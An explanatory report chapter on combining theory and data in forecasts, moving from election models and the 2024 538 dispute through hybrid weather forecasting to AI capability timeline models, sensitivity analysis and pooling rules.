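Forecasters can use theory to make a complete forecast, as well as to choose a model's inputs. Months before a vote, election forecasters make a forecast from fundamentals, such as economic growth and incumbency, and then correct it as polls come in. A forecaster with a theory of when AI will cross a dangerous capability threshold could likewise make a forecast from that theory and correct it with test results.

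### Weighting by precision

The simplest version treats the fundamentals forecast and the poll average as two estimates of a candidate's vote share. Each has a standard error, which measures how far it typically misses. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average gives each estimate a weight proportional to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

combined estimate = (f/s_f² + p/s_p²) / (1/s_f² + 1/s_p²)

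combined standard error = 1/√(1/s_f² + 1/s_p²)

Here f is the fundamentals forecast, p is the poll average, and s_f and s_p are their standard errors. Suppose the fundamentals forecast is 51% with a standard error of 3 points, and the poll average is 48% both early and late in the campaign.

| Polls | Standard error | Weight on polls | Combined estimate | Chance of passing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
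| Early | 4 | 36% | 49.9% | 49% |
| Late | 1.5 | 80% | 48.6% | 15% |

The forecast moves by more than a point even though the poll average hasn't changed. In *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, Nate Silver (2024), the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gives two reasons why polls miss. "Drift" is the movement in the polls before Election Day, and "error" is the amount by which the final polls are still wrong. If the two are independent, their squares add up to s_p². With random daily movements of 0.3 points, drift over 150 days is 0.3 × √150, or 3.7 points. If error is 1.5 points, s_p is then about 4 points. Drift shrinks to zero as Election Day approaches, so the polls automatically get more weight in the forecast.

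### Linzer's model

In *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, Linzer (2013) applied this idea to every state on every day of a campaign. The model uses the fundamentals to set a prior (the probability distribution a forecaster holds before seeing new data) for each state's vote on Election Day. It then links Election Day back to the present by assuming that opinion changes by small random amounts each day. Opinion has time to return towards the prior when the election is months away, but almost none in the last week. The model also separates national changes in opinion from local ones, so polls in Ohio help estimate opinion in a state with few polls.

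Linzer tested the model by replaying the 2008 election with 1,731 state polls. The main prior used economic growth, the president's approval rating and whether the president's party had held office for two or more terms. This prior's summer version missed the state results by 2.6 points on average. A much cruder prior, each state's average vote over the previous four elections, missed by 4.2 points. Once the model had all the polls, the average error was 1.4 points with either prior.

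The choice of prior mattered more in the summer. Four months before the vote, polls had reduced the error of the main prior's early version only from 3.4 points to 3.1, while reducing the cruder prior's error by a full point. Most of the improvement came in the last six weeks. The test was also fairly easy, because Barack Obama won comfortably and the final polls were accurate.

The forecaster still has to decide how confident the prior should be. Linzer could test this choice only because he knew the election result. He found that prior standard errors below about 5.6 points for a closely contested state (a precision of 20 on the log-odds scale) made the final ranges misleadingly narrow.

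*An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes the *Economist*'s model, which builds on Linzer's design. It adds corrections for each pollster's usual lean and for whether a poll adjusted its sample for party support. It also adds error terms that can push polls in many states in the same direction.

### How little the fundamentals settle

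Political scientists disagreed widely about the 2008 presidential election even when they used similar historical data. Linzer cites one published forecast that gave Obama a 72% chance two months before the vote, another that called the race a toss-up, and a third that gave his opponent John McCain an 83% chance.

*Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing* (Lauderdale and Linzer, 2015) argues that most such forecasts are overconfident. With so few past elections, forecasters can't measure the effect of each factor precisely, and they have many plausible models to choose from. Forecasters had generally ignored both problems, as well as the uncertainty in turning a national vote into an Electoral College result. Using elections from 1952 to 2012, Lauderdale and Linzer concluded that a typical 95% range should be about ±7 points nationally and ±10 points in a state.

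The standard error would then be about 3.6 points instead of the 3 in the example above, so the early polls would get 44% of the weight instead of 36%. A forecast of 51% would range from 44% to 58%, which includes everything from a heavy defeat to a landslide victory.

### Polls that miss together

Averaging many polls reduces random sampling error but not the errors they share. In 2016, polls showed Hillary Clinton narrowly ahead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and she lost all three. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) attributes the error in Midwestern polls partly to samples with too many highly educated voters. Votamatic, Linzer's forecasting site, reran its 2016 model without the two largest pollsters, which had supplied 29% of the polls, and got essentially the same forecast.

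Shared errors make an upset much more likely. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning each of three states and needs only one of them. If the states' errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the errors always move together, that chance is 20%.

By 2020, many pollsters had corrected for education, but the error was larger than in 2016. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by 3.9 points nationally and 4.3 points in the states. Every method of sampling and interviewing erred in the same direction. Polls from the last three days were no more accurate than those from the last two weeks, so late changes in voters' preferences didn't explain the error. The task force couldn't identify the cause, because nobody knew how people who refused to answer polls had voted.

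Polls overstated Democratic margins again in 2024. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from the American pollsters' professional association, puts the average overstatement across all offices at 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. Three misses in a row in the same direction are historically unusual, and since the 1930s polls have underestimated each party about equally often. The *Economist*'s 2024 model did not assume in advance that polls would lean toward either party, because pollsters try to correct their past errors. Andrew Gelman, who worked on the model, acknowledged before the vote that this might waste information, since polling errors within a state tend to persist from one election to the next.

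The model did allow for a shared miss in either direction. Gelman (2024), in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, put the remaining uncertainty about national polling bias at around 2.5 points even on Election Day. If each poll also has an independent sampling error of 2 points, the standard error of an average of n polls is:

√(2.5² + 2²/n)

That is 3.2 points for one poll and 2.5 for a hundred. If the late polls' standard error in the first example were 2.5 points instead of 1.5, the combined estimate would rise only from 48.6% to 49.2%, but the chance of passing 50% would rise from 15% to 34%.

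### The dispute over 538's 2024 model

In July 2024 Silver publicly criticised the new model at his old site, by then called 538. G. Elliott Morris, who had helped create the *Economist*'s 2020 model, had built it. On 18 July, three weeks after President Biden's disastrous debate against Donald Trump, 538's model gave Biden a 53% chance of re-election. Silver's model gave him 28%, and the *Economist*'s gave the Republicans 75%.

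The published figures show roughly how much weight each forecast put on the polls. In the table, positive numbers are Biden leads in percentage points. The implied weight is how far the combined forecast is from the fundamentals toward the polls, as a share of the gap between the two.

| Forecast | Polls | Fundamentals | Combined | Implied weight on polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver, national | −2.0 | +2.5 | −0.65 | 70% |
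| 538, national | −1.9 | +3.3 | +2.6 | 13% |
| 538, Pennsylvania | −3.9 | +1.0 | −0.3 | 27% |
| 538, Wisconsin | −2.7 | +0.2 | +1.3 | Outside the range |

Silver objected that 538's own chart showed more uncertainty in the fundamentals than in the polls, so the polls should have had the larger weight. Biden's chances in 538's forecast had risen since the debate, while its polling average had moved two points towards Trump. More generally, he argued that a fundamentals prior is based on so few elections that forecasters should readily give it up once they have enough polls. He also thought 538 expected too much drift, because its estimate used polls going back to 1948 and fewer voters change their minds in a polarised country.

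Morris defended the model as a hedge. In Decision Desk HQ's *Biden's odds best since May in new 538 model*, he said economic and political indicators pointed to a Biden win of about three points, at odds with the national polls. An unnamed source told Semafor, in *The only place Biden is winning*, that 538 distrusted state polls taken long before the vote and allowed for more polling bias than its rivals did.

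In *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, Gelman (2024) argued that the weight July polls deserved depended mainly on how far opinion could still swing. In 1988 Michael Dukakis lost a large summer lead to George H. W. Bush, and if swings of that size were still possible, July polls deserved little weight. Gelman also pointed out that Silver had once been just as cautious. Silver now called a 35-point range for Pennsylvania too wide, but his own 95% range for Florida in August 2020 was 32 points wide.

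The Wisconsin forecast looks like an error, since it favours Biden more than either the fundamentals or the polls do. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested a possible explanation. The fundamentals put Wisconsin 3.1 points to the right of the country, while the polls put it only 0.8 points to the right. If the model took the national result mainly from the fundamentals and Wisconsin's relative position mainly from the polls, its forecast for the state could fall outside the range between them. Gelman thought such oddities probably came from the way the model linked the states, though he didn't rule out a bug.

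Biden withdrew on 21 July. A month later, 538 (2024) conceded that the model had overemphasised the fundamentals. It calculated that the polls should have had 74% of the weight in Pennsylvania, which would have given Trump a lead of 2.6 points instead of 0.3. The ranges it published don't quite give 74%. The fundamentals range was "about 30 points". If that is the full width, the formula gives the polls 53% of the weight and Trump a lead of 1.6 points. If it means 30 points either way, the polls get 82% and Trump's lead is 3.0 points. In both cases, the forecast was too close to the fundamentals.

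The problem came from how the model simulated drift in opinion. It had little information about how opinion would move in dozens of linked states, so it relied on the fundamentals. Backtests had not exposed the problem, which became obvious only when the polls and fundamentals diverged. 538's replacement model made separate forecasts from polls and fundamentals, then averaged them, giving polls 65% of the weight 200 days before the vote, 81% at 69 days and 98.5% on Election Day.

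Silver was therefore right that the model wasn't weighting its sources as its stated uncertainties required. How much drift to expect in July is still an open question, and Trump's later victory over Kamala Harris doesn't settle it, because it was a single result against a different candidate.

### A theoretical starting point for AI

An AI forecaster can start with a theoretical distribution over the dates when AI might cross a capability threshold, perhaps from a model like Cotra's, and update it with each new measurement. For each period, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability by the chance of seeing the new result if the threshold is crossed in that period, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. In this invented example, the new result is a sharp rise in the best score on a biology test.

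| Threshold crossed | Prior from theory | Chance of the result | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 20% |
| 2028–2030 | 40% | 60% | 0.24 | 60% |
| 2031–2035 | 30% | 20% | 0.06 | 15% |
| Later or never | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 5% |

The third column is the hardest to fill in, because the forecaster has to judge how test scores relate to the dangerous ability. A year without a crossing is also evidence. If 2027 ends without one, and the tests were good enough to detect it, the forecaster removes the first row and rescales the rest, which raises the probability of a crossing in 2028–2030 to 75%.

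Benchmark results can share an error, as polls do. The model may have seen material similar to the tests in training, or its developer may have concentrated on the skills that all the tests measure. Suppose scores on a second biology test show the same rise. Treating them as independent evidence would cut the chance of a crossing after 2030 from 20% to about 6%. But if the second score would almost certainly have risen whenever the first did, the chance should stay close to 20%.

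The 538 dispute suggests a simple safeguard for more complicated models. Whenever theory and data give clearly different dates, the forecaster should work out the weight the combined forecast implicitly gives to each, as in the table of election forecasts, and compare it with their stated uncertainties. This check is useful because a backtest may not reveal a faulty weighting if theory and data agreed in the past.

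Forecasters should also avoid revisions they can predict. Gelman and colleagues explain that polls can move in a predictable direction, but a good forecast already includes the expected movement. When the magazine *Slate* wrote that 538's forecast would turn against Biden as the vote approached, Gelman replied in *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024) that this would happen only if the polls stayed where they were. Similarly, someone who forecasts a dangerous AI capability for 2035, but expects the next few test results to move that date earlier, should choose an earlier date now.

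### Why time alone does not favour the data

Election models give polls more weight as a campaign goes on because the election has a fixed date, and opinion has less time to drift as that date approaches. The date when AI will cross a capability threshold is unknown, so a forecaster in December 2026 may be one year from the crossing or ten, and can't tell from the calendar how much the trend could still change.

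Pollsters also ask about the vote that decides the election, whereas most AI tests measure a proxy. Suppose a theoretical date has a standard error of three years, and uncertainty about how the proxy relates to the real ability adds an independent standard error of four years to the date extrapolated from the trend. Even a perfectly measured trend would then get only 36% of the weight, the same as the early polls in the first example, and more results from the same test would not raise that share.

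The data may even deserve less weight as models improve. METR's version 1.1 tasks became too easy to measure the best models precisely, and OpenAI has retired most of its original tests for the Critical level in biology. Polls usually become more informative as an election approaches, but an old benchmark may be close to useless by the time a model nears the threshold. Data deserve more weight when they come from tests that measure something closer to the harm, such as controlled trials of how much a model helps people with laboratory work.

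Questions about test results are much more like elections. If a forecaster asks whether a model will reach certain cut-off scores before 1 January 2028, the closing date is fixed and the scores measure the outcome itself. Recent scores should count for more as the date approaches, provided the test doesn't change. The same scores deserve less weight in a forecast of whether the model could really help someone build a weapon.

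AI forecasters also have less basis for choosing the width of their prior. Election forecasters can compare their fundamentals with about twenty past results, which is too few for a precise check, but there are hardly any outcomes for checking theories of dangerous AI capabilities. AI forecasters could instead use two priors, as Linzer did, and update both a brain-based forecast and one from the Direct Approach with the same measurements. If the resulting dates are still years apart, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of theory, and the forecaster should publish both dates.

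## Building theory and data into one model

Election models use one complete forecast to correct another, while a hybrid model uses theory for some parts of the problem and data for the rest. Weather forecasting provides the best evidence on when hybrid models work, because forecasters can check a new design against the weather every day.

### Learned large scales, physical small scales

Traditional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. Newer ones learn patterns from decades of past weather. They now predict large-scale features better than the physics models do, but they are weaker on local detail such as peak wind speeds. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through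 spectral nudging*, joined them by adding one term to the physics model's equations:

rate of change of X = physics − f × g × (X_physics − X_learned)/τ

X is either the spin of the air or its humidity-adjusted temperature. The extra term pulls the physics model towards the learned forecast, and τ, set to 12 hours, controls how strongly. If nothing else acted on the gap between the two forecasts, 37% of it would remain after 12 hours and 14% after a day. The method is called spectral nudging because it splits the atmosphere into waves of different lengths and pulls only on some of them. Here it pulls on waves longer than about 2,000 km, and the physics model alone determines the shorter ones.

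The factors f and g turn off the pull where the learned model has no advantage. The physics model does better on its own just after the start of the forecast, so f increases gradually over about the first 12 hours. Learned models are no better than the physics model in the stratosphere, so g falls gradually to zero above the lower atmosphere.

ECMWF's researchers ran 15-day forecasts every day from 20 October 2025 to 12 May 2026. Each forecast was an ensemble of 50 runs from slightly different starting conditions, and the researchers paired every physics run with a learned run from the same conditions. This pairing matters because the hybrid takes on the learned model's spread as well as its accuracy. In earlier tests, careless nudging had made the ensemble too narrow and therefore overconfident.

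The hybrid's forecasts stayed useful for up to two days longer than the physics model's in the tropics and about half a day longer elsewhere. In the best case, its forecast for day seven was about as good as the physics model's for day five. Its advantage over the purely learned model is less clear.

| Forecast | Physics only | Hybrid | Learned only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale wind and temperature | Worst | Much better | About the same as the hybrid, better for tropical temperature |
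| Wind near the ground | Slightly behind the hybrid | Best | Worst |
| Temperature near the ground | Worst | Slightly better | Best by a clear margin |
| Tropical cyclone tracks | Worst | 12–24 hours gained | 12–36 hours gained |
| Peak winds in tropical cyclones | 10–15 knots too weak | 10–15 knots too weak | 23–30 knots too weak |

The learned model alone is therefore the better choice for someone who only needs temperatures. The hybrid is better for someone who needs both a cyclone's path and its strength. Some of its advantage on wind probably comes from its finer grid (9 km, against 28 km for the learned model), so a learned model with a finer grid could narrow the gap. Surface forecasts improved by up to 15% when measured against ECMWF's own reconstruction of the weather, but typically by only 1–3% when measured against weather station readings.

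The result has also held over a longer period and with other models. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, tested single forecasts instead of ensembles over almost two years and gained up to 1.5 days in the tropics and 12–18 hours elsewhere. In 2024, Canadian forecasters had gained up to 34 hours with different physics and learned models.

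ECMWF's researchers could choose the dividing line by experiment. They tried nudging waves down to about 1,000 km, which added only 1–2%, and down to about 500 km, which added nothing more. They also tried nudging another property of the wind, but dropped it because it created a false tidal pattern in the tropics. People forecasting AI capabilities have no daily outcomes to test against, so they must use judgement to decide which parts to leave to theory, and their theory is much less certain than atmospheric physics.

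### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model is the most detailed attempt to do this for AI. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, the original version reached a date in five steps:

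1. Relate METR's time horizon to effective computation.
2. Choose the time horizon that would amount to an Automated Coder, and read off the effective computation it requires.
3. Project computing power, research staff and algorithms forward. Algorithms improve with research effort, but each further gain takes more effort than the last.
4. Let AI do more of the coding as it improves, which speeds up the research in step 3.
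5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The share of runs that reach the requirement by a given year is the probability for that year.

The model's next stage is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make all human researchers unnecessary. This is close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, which is one half of the company's AI research threshold. To reach this stage, AI also needs research taste.

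| Input | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|
| Time horizon and its doubling time | Measured |
| Computing power and staff | Measured up to now, then projected |
| How much AI speeds up developers (from August 2026) | Measured, but the measurements disagree |
| Revenue of the leading AI company (from August 2026) | Measured |
| Level of each measure that amounts to an Automated Coder | Argued |
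| Whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last | Argued |
| How quickly research gets harder | Argued, with some help from past progress |
| How quickly AI gains research taste | Argued, with early results from one test |

The forecasters adjust the model's result to get their final forecast. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

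People who use the same equations can still disagree widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They differed more on how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All three had the same public measurements, so the inputs they set by argument and their final adjustments must account for most of the gap.

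Researchers can, however, use a model of the research process to answer questions that they can't answer with a trend line. For example, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a rule that companies must wait before using each new AI model for their own research. In their model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays weren't longer because companies continued their research with the previous AI model. These figures depend on all the inputs that rest on argument, but the mechanism is plausible without them.

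### What moved the forecast

The group has revised its forecast four times since its first model, published with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new account of how partly automated research speeds up progress |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the time horizon |
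| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Developer speed-up and revenue added as inputs |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had doubled its pace |

The December revision moved the date three to five years later. The group had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automated, and it says this change in expectations mattered more than any new measurement.

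April's change came mostly from data. AI Futures Project added new models and METR's revised task set, and Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at an 80% success rate. Both changes were reactions to the same run of impressive models, but only the change in doubling time was based on measurement. The update doesn't separate their effects, but a simple calculation shows their rough size. If the 80% horizon starts at an invented 2.4 hours and doubles steadily, and a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon reaches the old requirement in 62 months at the old doubling time. The shorter doubling time alone removes 17 months, and the lower requirement alone removes nine.

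By August, AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in the time horizon, conceding that nobody knows which horizon amounts to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The other starts from the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight because they found it easier to say how much uplift would amount to an Automated Coder.

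All three routes gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because one person chose the inputs for every route, and the routes share one projection of effective computation, so an error in that projection would shift all three dates together. The group also admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

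The newest update followed a much larger surprise, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

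They responded by keeping only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They got a later date when they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because that speed-up implied slower growth than most of the remaining runs had. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

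Filtering is a legitimate way to update, and works like the table of threshold dates in the section on elections. But when so few runs survive, the new forecast comes from combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered extreme. If the equations are wrong, the surviving runs may match November's speed-up by chance and be wrong about what follows. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

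Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes two objections that matter for dangerous capabilities. The first is that more computing power for experiments may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. The second is that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, whereas the model assumes that a superhuman researcher soon leads to AI that beats experts in nearly every field. This second objection is especially strong for biology, because biology needs laboratory data. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise treats METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

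Forecasters also need to check milestones against the threshold itself, since a doubling in the pace of progress is enough to meet Anthropic's. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" it. A safety team that had used the Automated Coder milestone as a stand-in for the threshold would have planned for too late a date.

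### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a version with eight, which Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours. It leaves out both the time horizon and research taste, and follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

research output = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

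growth in S = research output × S^(1 − β)

C is computing power, S is the efficiency of algorithms and L is the number of human researchers. E is the effective computation at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. The exponents α and ζ set how much output rises with labour and with computing power, and β sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Since people work only on the tasks AI can't do, automating half of all tasks doubles the effective research staff.

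A rough calculation puts 99% automation in mid-2031. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 S was growing fivefold a year and C 2.6-fold, so effective computation was growing 13-fold a year, or by 2.56 in natural logarithms. Going from 40% automation to 99% is a rise of five units of log-odds. If each unit requires the logarithm of effective computation to rise by 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range for 1/v, the total rise needed is 14.25, which takes about five and a half years. The full model also allows for slower growth in computing power after 2029 and for changes in the pace of research. Its median is in 2032, though the post gives both the middle and the end of that year.

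Kwa chose three assumptions to make the forecast conservative: the time horizon trend doesn't accelerate, AI never automates quite all of the research, and abundant work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. In most runs, AI still transforms research by the mid-2030s. This is useful evidence that the AI Futures Model's general conclusion doesn't depend on its complexity, but weaker evidence about the date, because Kwa based the inputs largely on other AI forecasts and on asking around.

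The November estimate is hard to reconcile with this model too. Because α is at most 0.35 in the model, a 1.7-fold increase in research output from automation requires 1/(1 − f) to be at least 1.7^(1/0.35), or 4.6, which means AI would have to be doing at least 78% of the research tasks. Kwa estimated in January 2026 that the share was 25–50%, and it could have passed 78% by November only if several inputs were near the fast ends of their ranges. Either AI automated research much faster than two different models allowed, or the estimated speed-up is too high.

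Kwa wanted to backtest the model but thought this was probably impossible because AI had automated so little research before 2025. The AI Futures Model has the same problem. A forecaster can backtest its trend in time horizons, but not the feedback loop that makes its forecast dates early.

### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

The *AI 2027* scenario describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. A separate forecasting model that accompanied the scenario gave median dates in 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder.

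In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One complaint was that the AI 2027 forecasters had assumed the shape of their most important curve. They gave a large share of the probability to a trend in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal found little justification for this shape and showed that the model's curves fitted METR's past measurements poorly.

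The shape matters because such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the next doubling takes five months and each later one is 10% shorter, all the doublings together take 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months, wherever the curve starts. Going from a horizon of one hour to a target of 2,000 hours would take 55 months with steady five-month doublings and 34 months on the accelerating curve. If the true starting horizon were one second, steady doubling would take 114 months, but the accelerating curve would still take only 45. A 3,600-fold measurement error would therefore move the accelerating forecast by less than a year, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed curve, even though it looks data-driven.

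Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, and paid a $500 bounty for them. They said superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility and challenged critics to produce a better model. Lifland later added that the corrections might move the median significantly.

There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible. But the argument doesn't show when the bend would begin or how sharp it would be, and forecasting the next few years requires knowing both.

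The criticism still partly applies to the newer model. The shape of the curve is now an explicit input that users can change, and much more effort went into modeling the feedback from automated research. But METR found that changing the curve's shape alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August version relies less on that input because it gives the most weight to uplift. However, it also assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-curve, which levels off above 100%, at 105% by default, so that AI eventually does all of them. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

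Better agreement with METR's tests would not resolve every objection to the scenario. In Naam's comparison with real work inside OpenAI and Google, the scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times too long at an 80% success rate.

The newer model fit the data badly on its first hard test, when November's estimate fell in a range to which it had given less than a 4% chance. Many readers of titotal's critique would have expected an error in the opposite direction. The forecasts have since moved back near 2027, but because of an estimate of how much AI speeds up research that neither the old model nor titotal had, so the move doesn't vindicate the original curve.

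### Finding the input that moves the date

The remedy suggested for Cotra's model, rerunning a forecast with different inputs, is called a sensitivity analysis. For a hybrid model:

1. List every input, including the shapes of the curves and any adjustment made at the end.
2. Mark each one as measured or argued. For a measured input, record how far the available measurements disagree.
3. Rerun the model with each input at a low and a high value that an informed critic would accept.
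4. Change inputs together if the same error could affect them all.
5. Publish the input that moves the date most, with the dates at both ends of its range.

The simple uplift model from August 2026 has only three inputs, so the whole procedure fits in a small table. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus one, the part of a developer's speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((target uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1))

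Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time d of five months and a target of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. For the present uplift, the table uses the lowest result from a METR study of developers and the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The fast doubling time also comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The slow doubling time and both target values are illustrative.

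| Input | Type | Range | Automated Coder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | Measured | 4 to 1.04 | September 2027 to April 2030 | 31 months |
| Doubling time | Measured | 3.5 to 7 months | November 2027 to February 2029 | 15 months |
| Target uplift | Argued | 10 to 40 | December 2027 to October 2028 | 11 months |

The most influential input here is METR's measurement of uplift. METR thought the result was too low because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. The result was also already six months old by August. Staff surveys' estimates are probably too high. If they exaggerate the present uplift, they may also exaggerate how fast it is growing, so the inputs for present uplift and its growth should move together. The forecast is May 2027 with both at their fast values and October 2031 with both at their slow values.

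An input marked as measured may therefore still be uncertain. In this model, repeated trials of how much AI speeds up developers inside the leading companies would narrow the forecast more than further debate about what counts as an Automated Coder. The table also assumes steady doubling, so a forecaster should rerun it with a curve that speeds up and one that levels off before publishing a range.

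## Averaging separate forecasts

A forecaster with several models that disagree can average their forecasts instead of building a hybrid model, which would require deciding which parts of the problem to leave to theory. The arithmetic takes minutes, but whether averaging helps depends on how the models' errors are related.

### When an average beats its members

Suppose one model forecasts that AI will cross a threshold in 2028 and another forecasts 2034, so the average is 2031. If the crossing comes in 2030, the models miss by two and four years and the average by only one. If it comes in 2026, the models miss by two and eight years and the average by five, so the average beats only the worse model. Weigel (2011), in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, derives the general rule:

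squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

For a crossing in 2030 this gives 10 − 9 = 1, and for 2026 it gives 34 − 9 = 25. On this measure, the averaged forecast's error is never larger than the members' mean error, and averaging helps most when the members disagree most. For any single outcome, though, at least one member does at least as well as the averaged forecast. Averaging helps in the long run if different members do best on different occasions and nobody can tell beforehand which member will do best.

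When models forecast probabilities, a pooled forecast can even beat a member that is better than all the others in every situation. Weigel and colleagues showed in 2008 that this happens only if the members are overconfident. A toy model of a weather ensemble explains why:

outcome = μ + ε_x

one run of a model = μ + ε_β + ε_i

Here μ is the predictable part of the weather and ε_x is the part that no model can predict. The random term ε_i differs from run to run, while ε_β is an error shared by all runs of the same model. A reliable model has no ε_β, and its runs vary as much as the weather does. Pooling reliable models changes nothing, because they all give the same distribution. An overconfident model gives a distribution with the wrong centre and too narrow a range. If forecasters pool overconfident models with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and the differences between the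 models widen the range.

The table works this out for invented standard deviations of 1 for ε_x, 0.8 for ε_β and 0.6 for ε_i.

| Models pooled | Stated spread | Typical real error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

One model alone misses by more than twice its stated spread. With ten models, the two figures nearly match.

Even a poor model can improve the pool if it captures the signal μ and its only fault is overconfidence, but a model that misses the signal makes the pool worse. Weigel gives the example of a seasonal model that cannot reproduce El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. An AI forecast that leaves out growth in computing power might have the same defect.

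Running one model more times doesn't remove the error that all its runs share. Google DeepMind (2026) expanded its cyclone ensemble from 50 runs to 1,000, which captures rare outcomes better, but all 1,000 have the same ε_β. The many simulated runs of the AI Futures Model likewise count as one model.

Forecasters can also correct overconfidence by recalibrating a single model, widening its range to match its past errors. According to Weigel, this usually involves pulling the forecast towards the long-run average, which loses some of the signal. Pooling models can keep that signal, but real models' errors are often so similar that one recalibrated model does as well as the pool or better. Several studies suggest that using both recalibration and pooling works best.

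### Three pooling rules

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trend model gives a 60% chance that AI will cross a dangerous capability threshold within two years, while a theory-based model gives 2%. The simplest rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

With equal weights, the result is 31%. The forecaster could instead average the log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

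The two log-odds are 0.41 and −3.89. Their mean is −1.74, which converts back to 15%.

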